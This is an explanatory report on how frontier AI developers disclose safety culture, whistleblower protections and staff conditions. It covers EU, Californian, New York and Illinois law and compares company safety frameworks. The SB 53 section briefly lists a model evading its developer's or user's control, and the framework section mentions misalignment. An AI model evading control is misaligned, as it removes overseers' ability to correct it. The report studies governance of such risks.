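# What frontier AI developers disclose about safety culture and staff working conditions

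## What is safety culture, and what can a company disclose about it?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, priorities and expectations that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. The term comes from nuclear power, and aviation, the oil industry and health care later adopted it. It now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies publish documents about the dangers of their models, and parts of those documents cover who may object to a release, what happens to a person who does, how many people work on safety and what pressure they work under.

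### A term from Chernobyl

An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine that April. According to *Returning to the roots of culture* (2013), a review of the concept, the group counted a lack of safety culture, both at the plant and at national level, among the causes of the accident.

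The group did not define the term at first. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that plant safety issues receive the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Its two components are the framework that management builds and the way staff respond to it. The group added that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

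A later definition comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, in force since 2011, defines safety culture by a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", which it names as production, schedule and cost. This definition is more useful to an outside observer because a company's safety habits stay hidden until something, such as a deadline or a rival, gives it a reason to skip a test.

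Neither wording settled the definition of safety culture. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, count more than 51 definitions and repeat a colleague's remark that the concept has "the definitional precision of a cloud". Two companies can therefore both claim a strong safety culture and mean quite different things.

### Climate, and the freedom to speak up

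Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how their workplace treats safety. The term goes back to the Israeli scholar Dov Zohar. In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, the safety researcher Hudson regrets the choice of word, because "climate" would have suited the lasting culture and "weather" the changeable perceptions of staff. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, which presents a survey for hospital staff, treats climate as the more readily measurable part of culture but acknowledges that surveys generally miss behaviour, values and competencies. A developer that publishes a favourable staff survey therefore discloses something about its climate, but its employees may sincerely believe that safety comes first and still work by habits that put it second.

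Speak-up culture is the degree to which staff can raise concerns without fear and expect the company to act on them. The nearest official equivalent is the "safety conscious work environment" of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Safety culture* page describes a workplace where employers encourage staff to raise concerns, review those concerns promptly, rank them by their significance for safety, and resolve them with timely feedback to the person who spoke and to other employees. Most of these duties fall on management after someone has raised a concern, so a company that opens a hotline but leaves the messages unanswered meets only the first. The wording dates from 1996, when the NRC issued a policy on the subject after workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut suffered retaliation for whistleblowing.

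### From pathological to generative

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, and above all by how they treat people who bring bad news. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, reproduces his typology, in which pathological organisations punish messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them. Hudson and other researchers, working with oil and gas companies, expanded the three types into five stages and called the bureaucratic middle stage "calculative". The signs in the table below follow Hearts and Minds' *What is safety culture?*, which introduces a toolkit that the Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes for such companies.

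| Stage | Attitude to safety | A concrete sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | It matters only if someone might catch us | Staff hide safety concerns to keep production going |
| Reactive | It matters after an accident | Managers act once something has gone wrong, and complain that workers ignore instructions |
| Calculative | Our systems manage the hazards | Audits and data pile up, often without proof that they work |
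| Proactive | We look for what might go wrong next | Ordinary teams take over safety work, and the specialists advise them |
| Generative | It is how we do business | Managers know what is really going on because the workforce tells them |

The calculative stage is hard to distinguish from the higher stages using company documents, because it produces so much paperwork. Hudson grants that a calculative organisation can have an impressive safety record while safety remains an add-on. Hudson also argues that companies cannot skip this stage, since the higher ones need the same systems. If that is right, calculative, proactive and generative companies would all be expected to have a detailed, orderly safety policy, so having one distinguishes them only from companies at the lowest stages. The model deserves some caution because it grew out of one industry, and Hudson bases the claim about skipping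 stages on what "appears logical, at least", without a study that followed companies through the stages.

### Why a company cannot install a culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, warns against assuming that a company can move up a safety culture ladder by adding a training course and a committee. It takes up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system that can be installed. The paper argues that culture determines which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions. For example, culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the airline has already resolved to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

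The same reasoning applies to official critics. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent is a procedural exercise. A critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold, but the launch went ahead in 1986 and the shuttle broke apart.

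The paper is limited as evidence because its cases are mostly disasters. It cannot show how many hurried, secretive organisations never had a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also reject the concern about existential risk from future AI that drives much of the developers' safety work. Their argument about organisations does not depend on that view, and it holds for any hazard that people may neglect under deadline pressure.

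Kroll and colleagues describe an arrangement that works, at least where commercial incentives support it. Large internet companies keep their services running by using an "error budget", an agreed allowance of failure. When a service has used up its allowance, engineers can hold back new features, and managers accept the delay. Leaders can often still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome, and they must afterwards review what happened. Kroll and colleagues attribute the success to leaders who committed themselves in advance. An AI developer could disclose a similar safety rule in full: the threshold, who decides, and what an override requires.

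### Working conditions that bear on safety

Suppose a developer has promised to run a certain test before every release, and a team short of time runs only half of it. The public sees a result, but the engineer who ran the test knows what is missing and may be the first or only person who can report it. What happens next depends largely on staff working conditions, which here means contract terms, protection from retaliation, workload and release pressure, the staffing of safety teams, and the treatment of data workers.

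Contract terms govern whom the engineer may tell about a concern. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, can prevent the engineer from raising the concern publicly, even after leaving. Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person for raising a concern. A lost promotion or a transfer to dull work can discourage colleagues from speaking up, as dismissal can. In some places the law sets a minimum level of protection, and companies can promise more.

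Workload affects safety less visibly. The IAEA's advisory group wanted enough experienced staff for people to work "without undue haste or pressure", and its questions for plant operators included whether a clear policy limits overtime and who monitors it. The Chernobyl accident shows the danger of such pressure. According to Kroll and colleagues, the plant delayed a planned safety test by many hours, late into the night, so that nearby factories could have power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift took over a hazardous reactor without recognising the danger. At an AI developer, the equivalent pressure comes from a launch date, especially when a competitor also has a launch planned. Even in health care, where safety surveys are routine, the strain on staff gets little attention. Ellis and colleagues report that about 53% of the approaches to measuring safety culture cover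 resources such as staffing and time, but only 15.5% cover burnout and other aspects of wellbeing.

The staffing of safety teams involves both numbers and rank. Under the scheme of the IAEA's group, large nuclear organisations have an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. The group also suggested asking how the senior safety manager's standing compares with that of the heads of other functions, which a headcount does not show. Kroll and colleagues list safety review without veto power among the signs of bad incentives in AI organisations, and a team of any size can lack that power.

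Data workers label data, rate model answers or test models for harmful output, and most of them work for contractors. Older industries learned that a company's responsibility for safety extends to its contractors. The IAEA's group made plant operators responsible for making sure that outside suppliers do their part, and Hudson reports that oil companies came to require their contractors to have safety management systems and found it worthwhile to help pay for them. Similar reasoning applies to AI developers, who may use data workers' judgements to train and check their safeguards. A rater with too little time per item may mislabel a dangerous answer, and one who fears losing the contract may not report a disturbing pattern.

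### Where the disclosures appear

Companies' statements about their safety culture are scattered across documents that serve other purposes and have different readers. No company sets out its whole safety culture in a single document.

| Document | What it covers | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models | The public, governments and the company's own staff |
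| System card | The tests, risks and safeguards of one model, published with it | Customers and researchers |
| Risk report | A periodic argument about how large the overall risk is and why the developer accepts it | Policymakers and outside reviewers |
| Legal compliance framework | How the developer meets the terms of a particular law | Regulators |
| Whistleblowing policy | How staff report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company protects them | Current and former staff |
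| Survey answers | Replies to questionnaires from outside groups that compare developers | Researchers, journalists and the public |
| Stock-market prospectus | The business and its risks, before a sale of shares | Investors and financial regulators |

The audience affects what a company has reason to include. A prospectus covers at length what could go wrong, because investors can sue over a danger that the company left out. A system card accompanies a product the company wants people to use. Some texts have two audiences. For example, the IAEA's group described a safety policy statement both as guidance to staff and as a public commitment, so an engineer or a journalist can hold the company to it.

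### What is written, what is done and what results

A company may have a written rule that it must complete its safety tests before release. Whether the team completed them last month is a question of what is done, and whether the released model then caused harm is a question of what results. Hudson and Hudson (2021) argue in *Safety Culture Stories* that understanding a safety culture requires knowing both what the organisation says and what it does. Industrial experience supports this view. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974, petrochemical companies had to produce "safety cases", documents arguing that their plants were safe. Hudson recalls that many of these were shelved and left unused.

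The IAEA's group expected organisations to respond to its description of a good culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions, many of which require examples. Can staff cite examples of what the safety policy means? Can anyone identify a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety? Does a junior employee have a way to take a concern directly to the plant manager, and do people know about it? A company can answer such questions publicly with dates and numbers, which outsiders can check against what staff say.

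A company's safety results can be misleading. Hudson describes an oil company whose rate of injuries causing lost working time fell markedly, but a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people to restricted duties, which took them out of the count. A record without accidents is also weak evidence. Kroll and colleagues observe that it does not prove that nothing will fail, even though an accident does prove that something failed. This matters most for harms that are rare and severe.

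Their account of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender that collapsed in 2023, shows how much the levels can differ. The bank's risk department ran a stress test on its own models and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. Anyone who knew only that the bank stress-tested its portfolio would have counted that in its favour.

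## What does the law require developers to publish and to guarantee their staff?

Frontier AI developers first published safety frameworks by choice. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the California Legislature noted this practice but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. As of December 2026, binding rules apply in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. All these rules are mainly meant to control severe risks from AI models, so duties towards staff are a small part of each.

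### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet its duties under the Act.

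Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on internal practice, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, such a company has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

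The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models from before the start date comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

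### Measure 8.3 on a healthy risk culture

The rule that deals most directly with safety culture is Measure 8.3 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories undertake to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure lists seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

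- Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
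- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, learned through work for the company, that the person reasonably believes to be true.

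Kodama and Chen present the yearly notice and the ban on retaliation as commitments that signatories make. The measure's wording is weaker: it lists both only as "examples of indicators", so a company could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. Some indicators are also easier to satisfy on paper than others. An annual email covers most of the sixth, while the fourth and fifth depend on what staff experience and do. The seventh applies to anyone who has worked for the company, which would include contractors.

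Two measures concern the rank and resources of safety staff. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define who is responsible at every level of the company for managing systemic risk. One way to comply is to put a senior executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that this person does not also run research or product development. Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, but it sets no amounts.

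The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study published in October 2026, covers all three measures and concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It recommends priorities for each measure but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, so companies have less guidance on culture than on the division of responsibilities.

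### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The AI Office receives full versions of most documents the Code requires, but the public receives at most a summary.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of its approval inside the company | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
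| Model Report, which justifies accepting the risks of a model | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | A summary on the same condition, with high-level results and safeguards |
| Records of risk management processes and key decisions | Copies on request | Nothing |

Companies may omit sensitive commercial information from the summaries, and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The framework must describe who is responsible for managing risk, but the Code does not require the public summary to include this description.

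The AI Office can learn a good deal about working conditions from a Model Report, which must describe the access and other resources the company's own evaluation team had. Kodama and Chen list staff, computing power and time with the model among the resources evaluators should have, and note a recommended minimum of twenty business days before release. An official could therefore see if a team had only a week, but a reader of the public summary might not, because the summary needs to cover only the results and the safeguards.

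Once a model is on the market, signatories must also assess at least every 12 months whether they have followed their own frameworks. The assessment must cover any failures to follow them and the reasons. This information would help outsiders compare written rules with daily work, but the Code does not require companies to publish it.

The EU Whistleblowing Directive separately protects staff. According to Kodama and Chen, since August 2026 people whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act. Anyone can contact the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for a dedicated channel because they considered existing legal protection too limited.

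### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These thresholds can leave out well-known companies. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Three days later, Kodama and Chen also named Google and Anthropic among the developers under Californian and EU rules. An outsider who does not know how much computing power a company used cannot easily tell whether it meets the thresholds. The statute partly addresses this problem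 by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether others can verify who falls under them.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe ten matters, including the use of outside assessors, the review of safeguards before release and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out its processes. These practices are the closest the list comes to safety culture, and the statute does not specify which ones a developer needs. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators.

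The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for violations such as failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about compliance with the framework, or failing to comply with it. Voluntary promises therefore become legally binding once a company includes them in its framework. This makes a precise promise more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because breaking a precise promise can lead to a penalty.

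Every three months, large developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The public cannot obtain these summaries, incident reports or reports from covered employees through a public records request.

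### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If a catastrophic risk endangers public health or safety in a specific and substantial way, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting the danger, and it may not retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

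A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
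- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by humans, whatever their scale. It would not cover a safety engineer's concern that a new model would help a criminal carry out a cyberattack that could cost several billion dollars. It also excludes a danger that might kill 20 people, or one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. The Institute worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a novel risk meets the threshold.

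Employees have broader protection if they can point to a violation of the law. Under California's general whistleblower statute, any employee, covered or not, may report a suspected violation to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The engineer in the earlier example knows that a team ran only half of a promised safety test. If the company is a large developer and the promise is in its framework, skipping half the test may violate SB 53, and the general statute protects the engineer who reports it even if nobody was in danger. If the promise appeared only in a presentation to staff, the engineer would need some other legal violation to report.

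A contractor who tests the same model has neither protection. The Institute notes that California's general statute also excludes contractors, although companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but the contractor would risk the court deciding otherwise. The California Legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Its analysis of the amendments lists this change alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

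Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can anonymously make good-faith reports about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

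The Institute for Law & AI identifies several gaps in this process. A company could probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and the law does not expressly forbid it from trying. A person who reports in good faith but lacks "reasonable cause" for their belief has used the channel properly but cannot claim SB 53's protection against retaliation. The statute also does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the public or the press, even when danger is imminent.

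The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee may deter a company more. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also block the company's action while the case continues, and award the employee reasonable attorney's fees if the claim succeeds.

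### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as largely similar to SB 53, but with a more detailed framework and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of danger, including danger of significant harm to a single person, even when no one has broken the law. The contractor and the worried engineer in the Californian examples would therefore both be better protected in New York.

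Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the Californian and New York laws but adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. It is also the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could in principle find gaps between a developer's published rules and its daily practice that reading the rules would not reveal.

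The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As in California, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect contractors as well as employees. When Illinois acted in July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three state laws essentially a national framework for AI safety and transparency "even without federal action".

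### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

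The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), gives the terms the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

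The accord is not legally binding. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the published deadlines is for releasing findings to the public. The accord's terms concern controls on models, so an auditor could complete the work without asking staff whether they feel free to object.

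### What no rule requires

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to publish how many concerns its staff raised, how long it took to answer them or how many led to a change. Large developers in California could compile such figures, because their directors must see the reports every quarter. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, but only for covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so concerns that a company settled internally will not appear. The Code counts both active use of reporting channels and staff surveys as signs of a healthy culture, but it does not require companies to publish the numbers from either.

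Neither SB 53 nor the Code's measures on responsibilities, resources and culture mention working hours or require companies to publish staff turnover, the size of safety teams or the number of complaints about retaliation. The Code comes closest by requiring appropriate human resources, and the AI Office may see how many people evaluated a particular model. The changes that lawyers highlight in the New York and Illinois laws concern incident reports, frameworks, audits and whistleblowing, not hours or headcounts. The White House accord calls for an internal safety team but does not set its size.

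The rules are weakest for data workers employed by contractors. The ban on retaliation in Measure 8.3 could extend to them, but it is only an example of good practice, and SB 53 protects only employees. A developer can comply with both without publishing what its contractors pay these workers or how much time they allow for each item.

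## What do the published safety frameworks say about culture and internal practice?

California's SB 53 lets each company decide how much to write about its internal governance. Most of a safety framework covers how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it adds when a model has them. The governance section takes up about a page of Anthropic's framework and one paragraph of Google DeepMind's.

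Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. The evaluation group METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found some provision for accountability in all twelve, conditions for halting a deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts don't measure how strict the provisions are.

### Voluntary frameworks and compliance frameworks

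Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company addresses laws such as SB 53 in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, with internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company was still applying it in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in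 its upcoming model Astra.

OpenAI's compliance framework has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an OpenAI company in Ireland is responsible for the EU duties and a different OpenAI company for the Californian ones. Employees, users and automated monitoring can all flag safety incidents. Those who can propose changes to the framework include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

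If a company publishes one framework to comply with SB 53 and another voluntarily, the authorities may be unable to penalize it for breaking a promise to staff that appears only in the voluntary one.

The other companies' frameworks differ in age. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions, the latest being version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, after a draft in February. Meta's current text is version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced its 2025 Frontier AI Framework.

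### Who can stop a release?

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two executives make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally receive the decision after it is made.

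The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the decision to go ahead rests in major part on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. The rule requires outside approval where the temptation to follow competitors is greatest, but the executives who want to proceed also write the report justifying it. Version 3.4 does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer.

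OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership then decides. The leadership is responsible for "accepting residual risks" and can also make decisions without the group's participation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse the leadership's decisions.

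The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the advisory group. This would give the group a veto, which Kroll and colleagues regard as a mark of serious safety review. Under the current framework, a safety specialist who loses the argument with OpenAI's leadership depends on the board committee to take up the matter.

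Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. It requires the same for high-risk uses inside the company when the threshold concerns AI research or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The framework does not name this body or its members. Its governance section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which closely matches Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, but it does not specify who holds which responsibility. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body had the power to halt a release independently of the executives. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes other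 parts of the update but calls the governance section thin.

Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop development if a model reached the "critical" threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The threshold applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model could in principle stay below it if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI's framework allows the company to shut a system down temporarily but is vague about how it would make that decision. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a risk threshold to its release decisions.

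Some companies outside this group are more specific about the people involved. Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, lists the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board by office: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The chipmaker NVIDIA refers to risk management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene" but doesn't identify them. In METR's comparison, NVIDIA is one of the three companies whose frameworks set no conditions for halting a deployment.

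### Leadership, training, drills and surveys

Companies mostly express leadership commitment in a sentence or two about their intentions. xAI, for example, writes that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing models, a statement any company could make regardless of its practices.

Anthropic's version 3.4 includes a more testable commitment. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and promises to report whether it meets them. It acknowledges that this work may require sacrifices from several parts of the company and may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The American nuclear regulator's definition of safety culture centres on the same conflict. But the goals are not binding, and Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because the company has failed to reach it.

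The published frameworks contain little about staff training or emergency drills. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included mandatory security training for staff and a promise to develop procedures for incidents, such as pausing a model's training. Version 3.4 contains neither provision. Anthropic may still do both, but an outsider can no longer tell from the voluntary policy alone. Incident procedures may now belong in its compliance framework, as they do at OpenAI.

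Stelling and colleagues report only one staff survey in the frameworks. It is from xAI, which may ask employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". This survey would collect forecasts, whereas the one in Measure 8.3 of the EU Code covers raising concerns. A company could therefore run a survey like xAI's regularly without learning whether its staff are afraid to object to a launch.

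### How staff can challenge a decision

Staff can challenge a risk assessment only if they know what is in it. Anthropic commits to sharing each complete risk report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. OpenAI employees can request summaries of test results. The engineer in the earlier example knows that a team ran only half of a promised safety test. With access to the report, the engineer can check whether it mentions the missing half instead of having to guess what the decision-makers were told.

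The frameworks are less clear about what happens to an objection. Anthropic promises to seek internal criticism and pass it to the executives, the board and the trust, but nobody has to answer it. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early signs of risk, which could bring out worries that staff would not volunteer. The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI also include protection for people who report a breach.

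Audits could show whether companies do any of this. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit, and G42 commits to a yearly external audit of compliance. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic asked its staff for criticism, but would not judge whether the executives were right to proceed despite it.

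### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Within each area, criteria the researchers considered more important count for more.

Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the topic, 50% that it covers the topic moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. Definite wording such as "will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

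The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For governance, which includes culture and speaking up, the median is 20%.

| Company | Framework scored | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 24% | 38% |
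| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 16% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | | 18% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | | 54% | 75% |

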